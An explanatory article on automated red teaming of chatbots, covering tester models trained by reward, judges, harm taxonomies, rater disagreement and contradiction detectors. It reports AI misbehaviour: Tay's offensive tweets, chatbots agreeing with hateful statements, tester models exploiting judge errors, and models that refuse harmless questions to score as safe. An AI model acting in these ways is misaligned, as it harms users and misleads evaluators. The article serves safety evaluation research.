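# Automated adversarial testing of dialogue models for unsafe and inconsistent replies

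## What is adversarial testing of a dialogue model?

Adversarial testing of a dialogue model is the search for user messages that make the model reply badly. People can search by hand, as they mostly did for years. In automated testing, one program produces the messages, the dialogue model answers them, and another program flags the bad replies. Developers also call this red teaming and use it to find faults before the public does.

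A dialogue model is a language model that replies to a user turn by turn, where a turn is one speaker's contribution. The context is the conversation up to the message being tested. In a simple design, the model bases its reply on little besides the context. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) tested one such model, DeepMind's chatbot Dialogue-Prompted Gopher. The chatbot was a general language model that continued a document made up of a hand-written introduction and the dialogue so far.

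Dialogue models learn by imitating text that people wrote, which includes insults, slurs and bad advice. Yu and Sagae (2021), in *Automatically Exposing Problems with Neural Dialog Models*, worked with BlenderBot, a Facebook chatbot that learned first from Reddit discussions and then from cleaner conversations collected for training. The second stage made it polite most of the time, but human raters still marked about 9% of its replies as unsafe when Yu and Sagae had it continue conversations in which people had been baiting a bot.

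Dialogue models contradict themselves partly because imitation favours a reply that sounds right as the next line, and "I have a dog" and "I don't have any pets" both sound right in small talk. BlenderBot could also take in only 128 tokens (words or pieces of words), so in a long chat it could no longer read its own earlier claims. Current assistants read far longer contexts, so only the first cause still applies to them.

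The best-known public failure, Microsoft's chatbot Tay, predates all of these models. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter on March 23, 2016. Users set out to provoke it, it posted racist and sexist tweets, and Microsoft took it offline within 16 hours. Vanian (2016) reported in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* that Peter Lee, the company's head of research, apologised that Friday. Lee wrote that Microsoft had prepared for many types of abuse but "had made a critical oversight for this specific attack."

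Tay is a slightly imperfect example. Many of its worst tweets merely repeated what a user had told it to repeat, and Microsoft had designed it to learn from the people it talked to, whereas the tests described here probe a model that stays fixed while it answers. But Tay also denied the Holocaust when a user simply asked whether it had happened. Perez and colleagues start from Lee's admission and argue that people who write tests by hand will miss some failures, and that a program that generates very many tests may catch a few of those.

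### The search problem

Given a context $c$, the task is to find a fluent message $x$ such that a judge marks the target model's reply $y$ as a failure. The target model is the dialogue model under test. Most dialogue models draw their replies at random from a probability distribution, so the same message can fail on one try and pass on the next. Strictly, then, a tester looks for messages with a high chance of failure:

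$$\max_{x \text{ fluent given } c} \; \Pr_{y \sim p_{\text{target}}(\cdot \mid c,\,x)}\big[\text{judge}(c,x,y)=\text{failure}\big]$$

Every method needs a source of messages, a model to test and a judge of its replies. Perez and colleagues used versions of one language model, Gopher, for all three. Given a one-line instruction, Gopher generated half a million questions that might open a conversation. The chatbot version of Gopher answered them, and a much smaller version, which the team had trained on human labels of offensive replies, flagged 18,444 of the answers (3.7%) as offensive.

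Any of these parts can change without the others. Messages may come from crowdworkers, a fixed list, or a tester model, which is a language model that generates them. The judge may be a person, a trained model or a few lines of code that check for a social security number. A failure rate therefore depends on the whole combination, and a new judge can change the rate even if the target stays the same. Using one family of models throughout has another drawback, which Perez and colleagues acknowledge. If the tester rarely generates questions about some group of people, offensive replies about that group go largely untested, and a judge with a similar bias may miss those that do occur. A search that finds no failures is evidence mainly about the kind of message it tried.

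### Failure rate, variety and naturalness

A useful set of test messages should succeed often, differ from one another, and read like something a user might send. Each aim is easy to reach if the others don't matter. Sending one winning message a thousand times gives a superb failure rate and a single finding. Sending random questions gives plenty of variety and few failures. Strings of gibberish can also push a language model into offensive text, but Perez and colleagues rule them out because they want failures that ordinary users could run into. (Somebody worried about determined attackers would have less reason to exclude gibberish.)

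Many papers report the failure rate as attack success rate, a term with at least two meanings. In *PersonaTeaming* (2026), it is the number of successful attacks divided by the number attempted. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) uses the share of test scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. The two measures can differ widely. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the tester makes 100 independent attempts per scenario, the first measure gives 1% and the second gives about 63%.

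*PersonaTeaming* measures variety with a common score, one minus Self-BLEU. Self-BLEU measures how much of a message's wording also occurs in the other messages of the set, so subtracting it from one gives a higher score to sets with less repetition. Because the score compares wording rather than ideas, two paraphrases of the same trick can count as diverse. Researchers usually measure naturalness by perplexity, which is low when a language model assigns a sentence high probability, or by human ratings of fluency and fit with the conversation.

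These aims still conflict, as they did in testing early chatbots. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports a tester that succeeded 85% of the time on the goals it trained for, against 34% for an untrained baseline. On other goals the gain was much smaller, 29% against 21%, and the trained testers' successful messages were on average slightly less varied than the baseline's. OpenAI has used trained testers in building every production model since GPT-5.2, and Wallace and colleagues, who work there, list diversity among their explicit goals. They also want attacks to be valid, meaning that an attack may alter only what a real adversary could. Much of their work deals with instructions planted in web pages and files that a model reads while doing a task, a wider problem than the user messages considered here.

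### White-box and black-box access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines black-box access as the ability to send inputs to a system and analyse its outputs. White-box access adds the model's weights (the numbers learned in training), its activations (the numbers it computes as it processes an input), and gradients, which show how a small change in one number would change the result. If a message almost draws an insult, a black-box tester can only reword it and try again, while a white-box tester can calculate which changes would make the insult more likely.

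Grey-box access covers the range between black-box and white-box access, such as seeing the probabilities that the model assigned to each word. Researchers use these labels loosely. Wallace and colleagues describe their access to the target as black-box, although their tester often sees those probabilities, which Casper and colleagues would call grey-box access. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines white-box access more strictly, to include knowledge of the training data.

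The testing method depends on how much access the tester has to the model. Yu and Sagae used BlenderBot's internals. Perez and colleagues assumed no such access, so that their approach would work on any target. Outsiders who test a commercial assistant normally have only black-box access. Casper and colleagues argue that this is a serious handicap, since there are far too many possible inputs to cover and the tester must guess where to look. NIST, however, calls black-box attacks the most practical kind, because they need only the interface that everyone has. A user could also trigger any failure found this way.

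### How good is the judge?

An automatic judge is often a classifier, a model that sorts its input into fixed categories such as "safe" and "unsafe". Its precision is the share of flagged replies that are unsafe, and its recall is the share of unsafe replies that it flags.

Take 1,000 replies, of which 100 are unsafe. A judge flags 120 and is right about 80 of them. Its precision is 80/120, or 67%, and its recall is 80/100, or 80%. F1 combines the two in a way that punishes a low value of either:

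$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} \approx 0.73$$

Plain accuracy would overstate how good this judge is, because it would score 94% when a judge that never flags anything would score 90%. Papers on rare failures prefer F1 for this reason. With the example judge, the measured failure rate would be 12%, while the true rate is 10%.

The share of flags that are wrong also rises as failures get rarer. If only 10 of the 1,000 replies were unsafe, and the judge caught 8 of them while making the same 40 false alarms, five in six of its flags would be wrong. Perez and colleagues suggest having a person or a second classifier check such a judge's flags. They regard missed failures as the more serious problem, because nobody rechecks the replies that the judge passed. Lowering the threshold for a flag catches some of these failures but produces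 more false alarms.

### Reinforcement learning and the KL penalty

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and reward. A tester model writes a message, the target replies, and the judge's score for the reply becomes the tester's reward. If the score is high, training makes that message and similar ones more likely. After many rounds, the tester writes messages that tend to succeed, without needing examples of successful ones.

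This training can go wrong because the tester learns to raise the judge's score, which is only a proxy for whether a reply is bad. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that, for reward models in general, a model that maximises a learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. A tester could find an odd phrasing that draws harmless replies the judge wrongly scores as bad, and then produce little else.

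The usual remedy is a KL penalty, short for Kullback–Leibler, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used it to keep a language model close to its state before reinforcement learning. Yu and Sagae carried the idea over to test messages. In the notation used above, the reward for a message becomes

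$$R(x) = r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(x \mid c)}{\rho(x \mid c)}$$

where $r(y)$ is the judge's score, $\pi$ is the tester as it now stands, $\rho$ is the reference model from which it started, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose training has raised the probability of one message from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10. The natural logarithm of that hundredfold increase is about 4.6, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty is 0.46, which reduces a judge's score of 0.9 to 0.44. A second message has only doubled in probability, so its penalty is 0.07. Its judge's score is only 0.6, but the penalty reduces it to 0.53, which makes it the better choice. The penalty thus discourages concentrating probability on a single message. It also discourages gibberish, which the reference model would almost never produce.

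A penalty this simple doesn't determine how much naturalness to give up. Ziegler and colleagues found that a model allowed to drift further from its reference earned more reward but wrote less natural text. In Perez and colleagues' experiments, the tester with the weakest penalty drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". It kept repeating one kind of question that worked, which is known as collapse.

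Lambert notes in *Lecture 10* of his course on training language models that many recent recipes for reasoning models and agents drop the penalty. He explains that these models learn from rewards a program can verify, such as a reward for a correct answer, which are much harder to exploit than a learned reward model. A classifier that scores insults is a learned model, so the old argument for the penalty still applies to a tester that trains against one.

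### Why unsafe replies and contradictions need different tests

A judge can often recognise an insult or a slur from the reply alone, so Perez and colleagues could look for offensive replies using opening questions, with no earlier conversation. That design would not work for contradictions, because a reply can only contradict something the same speaker said before. A test for contradictions therefore has to get the target model to make a claim first.

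Yu and Sagae give an example in which BlenderBot says its favourite music is country. When the next test message expresses a preference for classic rock, BlenderBot replies that country is bland and boring. The two replies contradict each other, but a safety judge would flag neither, and the message between them is ordinary small talk.

The safety classifier in that study was therefore given only four utterances of the conversation, while the contradiction classifier was given the full history. Safety classifiers still need some context. "Yes, I agree" is harmless after a remark about the weather but vile after a hateful remark about an ethnic group, and Perez and colleagues got poor results from safety classifiers that ignored the dialogue history. Which replies count as unsafe also depends on the policy in force.

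The test messages differ too. The easy way to draw an unsafe reply is to send an unsafe message, so Yu and Sagae tried subtracting a second penalty when the tester's own message was offensive. They saw no point in penalizing inconsistent messages in the same way, since these don't necessarily draw inconsistent replies. The easy way to draw a contradiction, common among crowdworkers, is to ask about a fact the bot has already stated, such as whether a self-described Spanish teacher speaks Spanish. Yu and Sagae consider such questions superficial, which seems a little harsh, since a real user might well ask them.

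Contradictions are also harder to judge than scores on deliberately written examples suggest. Yu and Sagae's safety classifier reached an F1 of 77 (out of 100) on unsafe replies. Their contradiction classifier reached 93 on dialogues in which people had written the contradictions on purpose, but only 59 on conversations between people and chatbots. A contradiction detector should not flag a reply that openly withdraws an earlier claim and gives a different answer, but it can't recognize such a correction by comparing two sentences in isolation.

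## Which replies count as unsafe?

A judge flags only what its designers trained or instructed it to flag, so every search for unsafe replies depends on how they define "unsafe". Early definitions were simple. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers with two labels, safe and not safe. Much of their training data came from Wikipedia comments containing personal attacks and from offensive messages that crowdworkers had written.

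A judge that labels replies only as safe or unsafe can find plenty of abuse, but its labels don't distinguish between insulting someone, encouraging a user's insult and giving dangerous advice. A judge trained mostly on examples of abuse will also tend to miss dangerous advice, which is usually polite.

### Starting the harm, agreeing with it, or posing as an expert

*SAFETYKIT* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2022) sorts the failures of chatbots into three types. In the instigator effect, the model itself produces harmful content, as Tay did. In the yea-sayer effect, it agrees with a harmful message from the user or otherwise responds to it badly. In the impostor effect, it gives a false impression of what it is or what it can do, for instance by passing as human or giving medical advice it isn't competent to give.

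Unsafe replies include more than bad language. A chatbot called Alana once read out part of a news article that declared Santa Claus dead, which is harmful only if the user is a child. A study participant told Apple's assistant Siri that they were taking OxyContin, an opioid, for back pain and asked how many drinks they could have that night. Siri set an alarm for 10 p.m., and the participant concluded that drinking was fine until then. The researchers who recorded the exchange rated the potential harm as death, but a classifier for insults would find nothing to flag in Siri's reply.

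Dinan and colleagues then tried to test for each type with existing tools. For the instigator effect, they sent five chatbots 180 messages of each of four kinds, from innocuous small talk to deliberate provocation, and ran the replies through a list of offensive words, a safety classifier and Perspective API, a free toxicity scorer. DialoGPT, a chatbot trained on Reddit threads, had 9% of its replies to small talk flagged by at least one tool, compared with 44% of its replies to openly unsafe messages and 19% of its replies to deliberately adversarial ones. Dinan and colleagues suggest the adversarial messages were subtler, so either the chatbot failed to understand them or the tools failed to detect the offence in its replies. The word list covered the narrowest range of harms and caught only 7% of the unsafe utterances in a separate labelled set of 500.

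To test for the yea-sayer effect, the team combined 17 demographic groups, 10 negative adjectives and three phrasings into 510 hateful statements, and checked whether the chatbots affirmed them. The check was hard to automate. More than half of DialoGPT's replies opened with a remark common on Reddit, that it didn't know why the user was being downvoted, and then agreed with the statement. A tool that treated any negation as disagreement therefore counted these replies as objections because of the "don't" in "I don't know why".

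Three of the researchers also labelled 75 of the replies by hand. They agreed fairly well on which replies affirmed the hateful statement, but decided that affirmation was a poor guide to whether a reply was appropriate. For example, a chatbot that answers a hateful remark with "I'm not sure what you mean by that" hasn't endorsed the remark, but it hasn't responded appropriately.

They included no test for bad advice in an emergency, although this failure had the deadliest example. They argued that the right reply depends on the emergency and on what the user already knows, and recommended a separate component that recognises such situations and gives a response informed by experts.

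### Replies that are harmless on their own

An earlier version of this scheme influenced Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Safety of Conversational Models*, who concentrated on replies that become unsafe only in context. Agreeing with a hateful remark is one case. Another is "Aren't you?", which becomes an insult when the user has just called the chatbot a troll. Sun and colleagues defined six categories of such replies:

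- **Offending User:** the model insults or mocks the user indirectly, for example by throwing an insult back.
- **Risk Ignorance:** it overlooks signs that the user's mental or physical health is in danger.
- **Unauthorized Expertise:** a general chatbot gives advice that calls for a professional, mainly in medicine.
- **Toxicity Agreement:** it endorses something hateful or violent that the user has said.
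- **Biased Opinion:** it expresses a prejudice about gender, race or religion in response to the conversation.
- **Sensitive Topic Continuation:** it takes a side on a controversial subject that the user has raised.

The DiaSafety dataset pairs about 11,500 replies with the single message before each, and 5,181 are unsafe. Most come from Reddit and the rest from chatbots and existing datasets. Crowdworkers first saw each reply alone, and the team kept only those that looked safe. For three categories, other crowdworkers then judged the reply together with the preceding message. For Unauthorized Expertise and Toxicity Agreement, classifiers did most of this second labelling, and people checked a sample. The team collected nothing for Sensitive Topic Continuation because opinions on what is sensitive vary too much between regions and individuals.

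Existing classifiers did badly on this collection. Given only the reply, the toxicity scorer that Dinan and colleagues had also used reached an F1 of 11.5 (out of 100) on the unsafe class, while random labels reached 48. Part of the reason is that Sun and colleagues had removed the replies that such a tool would catch. A fairer comparison is with the classifier that Xu and colleagues had trained on conversations with chatbots. It was given both the message and the reply and reached only 62. Sun and colleagues' own classifier scored 85, although it had the advantage of training on the same collection.

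The user's message matters more for detecting some categories of unsafe reply than others. Hiding it from classifiers trained for the individual categories lowered F1 from 85 to 63 on Offending User, but only from 94.5 to 91 on Unauthorized Expertise, presumably because the name of a drug next to a suggestion makes such a reply easy to recognize.

Scoring replies by category also revealed a weakness that a single safety score would have hidden. Of the three chatbot families tested, BlenderBot had the lowest share of unsafe replies overall, but not on Toxicity Agreement. Sun and colleagues suspect that its empathy training made it too ready to agree. That is only a guess, but it gives developers a specific fault to investigate.

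### The hazard lists of 2025 and 2026

Dialogue models in 2021 could chat, insult and agree, but current assistants can also write a convincing scam or explain a chemical synthesis. Newer definitions of unsafe replies take these abilities into account. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons that covers 12 hazards. Five are physical: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and weapons of indiscriminate harm. Five are nonphysical: nonviolent crimes, hate, privacy, defamation and intellectual property. The other two, sexual content and specialized advice, form a third group that developers may switch off where it doesn't apply to their product.

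A reply about crimes, weapons or self-harm may describe the subject but may not "enable, encourage, or endorse" the harmful act. Other hazards have their own conditions. For instance, a reply counts as defamatory only if it is verifiably false and likely to damage a living person's reputation. Specialized advice on health, law, money or elections is acceptable if it carries a disclaimer.

Further rules settle borderline cases. Judges assess the reply rather than the message that prompted it. A reply may share common knowledge unless the user shows malicious intent, but a plan of action assembled from public facts doesn't count as common knowledge. The assistant may write a story in which a character urges an accomplice to rob a bank, but it may not urge this in its own voice.

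This list is now a common reference. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety test for Arabic language models, adopts it but notes that many organisations still use their own definitions. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) builds a safety classifier on the 12 hazards so that its results can be compared with other classifiers', and includes DiaSafety in its training data. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) apply a later version of the standard to 11 of the hazards, leaving out specialized advice. They score each reply for "legitimization" and "enablement", which, as the names suggest, separates approving of a harm from helping to cause it.

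Newer lists are not simply longer versions of older ones. Here is how six kinds of reply fare under the written definitions:

| Reply | SafetyKit | DiaSafety | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insults the user, without touching on race, religion or similar traits | Unsafe | Unsafe | Acceptable |
| Agrees with a hateful message | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe if it demeans the group |
| Gives medical advice with a disclaimer | Depends on the situation | Unsafe | Acceptable |
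| Overlooks a user's suicide risk without encouraging suicide | Unsafe | Unsafe | Acceptable |
| Gives practical help with fraud or a weapon | No specific category | No specific category | Unsafe |
| Contributes to a harm that builds up over many turns | No specific category | No specific category | No specific category |

AILuminate's hate category covers only replies that demean people for sensitive personal characteristics. Ghosh and colleagues explicitly permit contempt for someone's profession, politics or criminal record, and an assistant that calls its user an idiot would also pass. This makes some sense in a standard meant as a minimum for every provider, but a model could be very unpleasant and still earn a good grade.

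The definitions differ even more on medical advice. Sun and colleagues used real medical consultations as candidates for unsafe replies, reasoning that a general chatbot shouldn't give such answers even when a doctor might. Ghosh and colleagues tell annotators to check for advice and a disclaimer, but not for accuracy. A wrong answer about a drug therefore passes if it suggests seeing a doctor, while a correct one fails without that suggestion. Siri's alarm would probably pass too, since it offers no advice. The rule is practical, though, because annotators without medical training can apply it.

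The self-harm category likewise covers replies that encourage self-harm but mostly leaves out replies that overlook warning signs in the user's messages. Ghosh and colleagues report a separate project that they say could contribute to a later version of the benchmark. In that project, psychiatrists at Stanford looked for unacceptable replies that an ordinary annotator may miss, and graded the user's messages by how strongly they suggest suicidal thinking.

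AILuminate tests one message and one reply at a time, and MLCommons excludes hazards that need a longer context or repeated interaction. Over several weeks, a user may come to depend emotionally on an assistant, or an assistant may confirm a delusion a little more firmly at each turn, without any single reply encouraging self-harm or a crime. Neither problem is among the benchmark's 12 hazard categories, so a good grade is not evidence that a model avoids them.

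### How much do raters disagree?

Even with a list of harms, people disagree about which replies belong on it. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, measured this disagreement by asking raters about a chatbot's last reply in conversations of up to five turns, in which people had tried to provoke the chatbot. For 350 of these conversations, 123 people in the United States rated every one, while most such projects use three to five raters per conversation. The team sought a balance of age groups and of racial and ethnic groups. It later dropped 19 raters for careless work, such as finishing suspiciously fast, which left 104.

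Each rater answered 16 safety questions, covering harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and policy violations. A single "yes" made that rater's overall verdict unsafe. About 60% of the verdicts were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure.

A trust and safety expert had also labelled every conversation, and five more experts had checked the label. The experts' label differed from the crowd's majority label in 34% of the conversations. In 30%, the experts said unsafe and the crowd said safe, and in 4% the reverse was true. Using the experts' labels instead of the crowd's would therefore add 91 conversations, or 26% of the total, to those counted as unsafe.

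This figure shouldn't be applied to everyday chat, because the researchers chose provocative conversations and balanced the sample between safe and unsafe labels, which makes disagreement among raters more likely. They also say they can't yet fully separate sincere differences of belief from mistakes and badly designed questions. The role of demographic background is also unclear. Latine raters agreed with one another most on one measure, but White raters did on two others.

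Raters in the United States and India judged a second set of 990 conversations, and *SimBench* (2025) reproduces one of them. A person says that they are fine, and the chatbot answers that they don't have to talk to it if they don't want to. Raters had to decide whether this reply was unsafe for any reason. One could read it as considerate or as a cold brush-off, and it is hard to see how further instructions would tell raters which reading to choose.

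Most datasets hide this spread by taking a majority vote among three people, as Sun and colleagues did for the labels that came from crowdworkers, and as Ghosh and colleagues did for the data that tuned their automatic judge. Suppose that 40% of the relevant population would call some reply unsafe. The chance that at least two of three randomly chosen raters do so is

$$3 \times 0.4^2 \times 0.6 + 0.4^3 \approx 0.35$$

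So the reply would get the label "unsafe" about one time in three, depending on who was working that day. Training a judge on such labels treats a chance result of sampling as a fact about the reply. Xu and colleagues kept a little more information by asking crowdworkers to guess what share of the population would object.

Ghosh and colleagues deal with disagreement by writing rules. Annotators must set aside their personal views, apply the policy, and lean towards "benign" when a message or reply is truly ambiguous. This should make labels more consistent, but it moves the disagreement to the writing of the policy. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that their international team wrote the guidelines in American English and in line with US cultural norms, without a period for public comment. Dinan and colleagues raise a related problem with majority votes, which can erase the views of minorities,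 including the people the offensive language targets.

### What a category list puts out of reach

A list of categories limits both the messages an automated search sends and the replies its judge flags. For AILuminate, suppliers were commissioned to write messages for the listed hazards, and each of the benchmark's two datasets contains 1,000 messages per hazard. Nobody wrote messages designed to bring out rudeness or emotional dependence, so such replies would appear only by chance, and the judge would mark them as acceptable.

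The restriction is stronger when a tester model learns from the judge's score. If the tester happens to ask an ordinary question and the target gives a sneering reply, a judge built on the 12 hazards gives that reply a low score. Training then makes the tester less likely to ask the question again, even though it exposed a real failure. More compute doesn't help, because it only moves the tester further towards the hazards on the list.

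Adding a category is sometimes not enough, because some harms can't be seen in any single reply. Ghosh and colleagues describe an ongoing study of gender stereotypes that compares the sentiment of a model's replies to two messages differing only in the gender of the person mentioned. Each reply might be unobjectionable by itself. In the search problem set out earlier, the judge receives only one context, one message and one reply, so it can't make this comparison. A test for bias therefore needs a different design as well as a new label.

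The list of hazards also affects AILuminate's overall grade. The benchmark has equal numbers of messages for each hazard, so defamation counts as much as weapons, regardless of how frequent or severe each is in real use. It also assigns each unsafe reply to the hazard of the message that prompted it. If a message about defamation draws advice on committing fraud, the benchmark records the failure under defamation, and a developer who reads only the grades will look for the fault in how the model handles defamation rather than fraud.

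### Why refusing everything passes

AILuminate gives its top grade, Excellent, only to systems with no more than 0.1% violating replies, or at most 12 in a test of 12,000 messages. Ghosh and colleagues observed no system that met this standard. A program that answered every message with "I can't help with that" would earn the grade, since a refusal doesn't enable or endorse anything. Maple and colleagues call a system that does nothing "vacuously safe".

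Real models can move part of the way towards that extreme. Xu and colleagues studied one remedy that runs a safety classifier on both the user's message and the model's reply, and substitutes a stock response or a change of subject whenever the classifier detects a problem. If the classifier raises too many false alarms, the safety score may still be excellent while the conversation becomes useless. Sun and colleagues found that larger chatbots were not safer than smaller ones, and speculated that the small ones benefited from giving vague, general answers.

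Three of the eight current models in Maple and colleagues' benchmark produced fewer unsafe replies to disguised harmful requests than to the same requests asked plainly. These three may really be robust, or the judge may have made errors. The models may also have learned to refuse anything that looks like a disguise, in which case they would turn away harmless messages written in a similar style.

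A safety score should be reported with a second score. Xu and colleagues plotted safety against how engaging people found the chatbot, and Maple and colleagues recommend reading safety results alongside tests of capability. Capability tests limited to mathematics and programming may still miss excessive refusals, because a model can do well on both but refuse every question that mentions a medicine. A more direct check would be to ask the model harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to store bleach safely in a house with children, and count each refusal as a failure.

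## How can a contradiction be detected automatically?

A reply contradicts an earlier one by the same speaker if the two can't both be true and the speaker doesn't acknowledge a change of mind. Contradictions have proved harder to detect than unsafe replies, even though this definition doesn't require a list of hazards. A detector must compare each reply with everything the speaker said before, and people differ on how literally to take "can't both be true".

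### What counts as a contradiction

*Dialogue Natural Language Inference* (Welleck, Weston and colleagues, 2018) uses a looser standard. It counts plain logical conflicts, such as having a dog and not having one, as well as pairs of utterances that the same person is unlikely to make. "I'm a lawyer" and "I'm a doctor" therefore conflict, although a few people are both. This standard is closer to what would puzzle a listener, but it requires judging what is likely, and two judges may disagree.

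An open correction is not a contradiction. Suppose an assistant writes that a museum closes at five, and later writes that it misread the page and the museum closes at six. The two times conflict, but the assistant has withdrawn the first. Had it simply written "six" the second time, the user would have two closing times and no way to choose between them. (Admitting a change doesn't make it a good one, since an assistant may drop a correct answer only because the user objected.)

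A model also doesn't contradict itself when it answers the same question differently in two separate conversations. A chatbot may tell one user that its favourite colour is blue and another that it is green, but neither user sees a conflict. Developers can reduce this variation by asking a question several times and taking the most frequent answer. Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, point out that this doesn't prevent contradictions, because the vote on each question doesn't take into account the answers to related ones.

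A contradiction is a conflict between a speaker's own statements, while a factual error is a conflict with the world. A chatbot that always calls dolphins fish is wrong but consistent. If it calls them fish and later mammals, it contradicts itself, even though the second claim is correct. A detector can therefore find a contradiction without knowing which claim is true, but a low rate of contradictions is no evidence that a model is accurate.

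### Comparing two sentences

Most detectors build on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, entails, contradicts, or is neutral towards another, the hypothesis. For example, the premise "I have a pet dog" entails "I have a pet", contradicts "I don't have any pets", and is neutral towards "I play chess".

Welleck and colleagues applied this task to chatbots with a persona, a short list of personal facts that the chatbot should not contradict. They assumed that every contradiction is between two sentences, either two utterances by the same speaker or an utterance and a line of the persona. A program trained to label sentence pairs could then check a whole conversation, one pair at a time.

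The training data, a dataset called Dialogue NLI, came from conversations in which people played assigned personas. Crowdworkers reduced each of 10,832 persona sentences to a triple such as (I, have pet, dog), and a program attached the triples to utterances that appeared to express the same fact. Two sentences with the same triple became an example of entailment. The team made contradictions by pairing sentences with conflicting triples, such as liking and disliking cooking or being short and being tall, and by changing numbers, so that three sisters became four. The dataset has about 310,000 training pairs, roughly a third of them contradictions.

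The best model labelled 92% of the test pairs correctly, compared with 35% for always choosing the most common label. At least two of three annotators had confirmed the label of every test pair. A slightly weaker model scored 90%, but only 47% when trained instead on sentence pairs based on image captions. It evidently didn't learn from captions how to recognise contradictions between remarks in a chat.

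Welleck and colleagues also used their best model to rerank candidate replies, lowering any that seemed to contradict the persona. In a test about possessions, the share of top-ranked replies that contradicted the persona fell from 32.5% to 9%. Both rates are probably higher than in ordinary chat, because the team put ten contradictory candidates into every example.

Dialogue NLI covers little besides personal facts. No persona triple would capture the contradiction when a speaker tells a friend to stay in touch with some old acquaintances and, two turns later, to forget about them.

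### DECODE

Nie, Williamson and colleagues (2020) built DECODE, a dataset for contradictions of any kind, in *I like fish ♠, especially dolphins ♥*. A detector must decide whether the last utterance in a dialogue contradicts anything earlier and, ideally, identify the utterances it contradicts. *MoCoRP* (2025), a study of persona-based dialogue, still names both DECODE and Dialogue NLI as datasets for work on consistency.

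Crowdworkers read the beginning of an existing conversation between two people and added one or two utterances, the last of which had to contradict what came before. They also marked the earlier utterances involved in the contradiction. To qualify, a worker had to classify five practice dialogues correctly. Each worker could write at most 20 examples, which kept one person's habits from dominating the data.

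This produced 17,713 contradictory dialogues. Three more workers checked some of them. All three found a contradiction in 65% of those, and none did in 8%. Nie and colleagues kept the 4,121 unanimous cases for validation and testing and used the other 13,592, all unverified, for training. They added an equal number of ordinary dialogues to each part.

The test set therefore contains only contradictions clear enough to convince the writer and three checkers, so a high score on it is little evidence of how well a detector handles borderline cases. The training set probably includes a fair number of dialogues that would not have convinced all three checkers.

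All of these contradictions were also written by people pretending to be inconsistent. For a more realistic test, Nie and colleagues had crowdworkers talk to a range of chatbots, including several versions of BlenderBot, and mark any reply in which the bot contradicted itself. Some workers were told to goad the bot into contradicting itself. After further checks by three people, the test set contained 764 human-bot dialogues, half of which end in a contradiction by the bot.

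### Reading the whole dialogue or comparing pairs

The simplest detector takes in the whole dialogue at once, with markers for who is speaking, and estimates the probability that the last utterance contradicts something before it. The alternative is to compare the last utterance separately with each earlier utterance by the same speaker and keep the highest score. If $y_1, \dots, y_{k-1}$ are the speaker's earlier utterances and $y_k$ is the latest, then

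$$\text{score}(y_k) = \max_{i<k} f(y_i, y_k)$$

where $f(y_i, y_k)$ is the estimated probability that $y_k$ contradicts $y_i$. The detector flags the utterance if the score exceeds a threshold, normally 0.5.

In one of the human-bot dialogues, for example, the bot asks what the user does for a living. The user says they work in a doctor's office, and the bot replies, "I am a stay at home mom." The user then asks how many children it has, and the bot answers that it has no kids yet but plans on getting married soon.

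The pairwise detector ignores the user's turns and makes two comparisons. Suppose it gives the bot's opening question and its last reply a score of 0.02, because a question about someone's job doesn't contradict anything. It gives "stay at home mom" and "no kids yet" a score of 0.95. (These scores are invented.) The detector flags the reply because the maximum score is high, and a developer can look at the highest-scoring pair to see what went wrong. A detector that takes in the whole dialogue gives a single probability, without showing which lines conflict.

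Nie and colleagues trained both kinds of detector on DECODE, starting from the same language model, RoBERTa. Their accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Test set | Whole dialogue | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogues with endings written by people | 96.9 | 93.2 |
| Human-bot dialogues | 70.0 | 84.7 |
| Human-written contradictions with the contradicted claim removed | 34.4 | 78.4 |

The whole-dialogue detector is better than the pairwise detector on text like its training data and much worse elsewhere. The last row shows why. It gives results for one of two diagnostic sets that the team made by altering the human-written test dialogues. In this set, they deleted the turns that the last utterance contradicted, which removed the contradiction from all 2,011 dialogues. The whole-dialogue detector still flagged about two thirds of them. It had apparently learned what the last line of a deliberately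 contradictory dialogue tends to sound like, and often didn't need the earlier claim. The pairwise detector wrongly flagged about a fifth.

The other diagnostic set has two random utterances inserted between the contradictory ones, to test whether a detector can still connect them over a longer distance. The pairwise detector still performed well on this set too.

Training data also mattered. A pairwise detector trained only on Dialogue NLI scored 75.3% on the human-bot dialogues, more than nine points below the one trained on DECODE. The gap was wider in identifying the earlier utterances involved in a contradiction, where the Dialogue NLI detector found 61% and the DECODE detector found 87%.

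However, a detector that ignores the other speaker can miss contradictions. If a user asks "Do you have any children?" and the bot answers "Yes, two", the answer doesn't mention children, so only a reader who has seen the question can tell that a later "I don't have any kids" contradicts it. Nie and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, giving the example of a pronoun that refers to something the other speaker mentioned.

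Long conversations also make false alarms more likely, because the detector compares each reply with every earlier utterance. If each comparison had an independent 2% chance of wrongly finding a contradiction, the detector would flag about 10% of consistent replies that came after five utterances and 45% of those that came after thirty. Real comparisons aren't independent, so the true increase is probably slower, but a threshold chosen on short chats may still be too low for the long conversations people have with current assistants.

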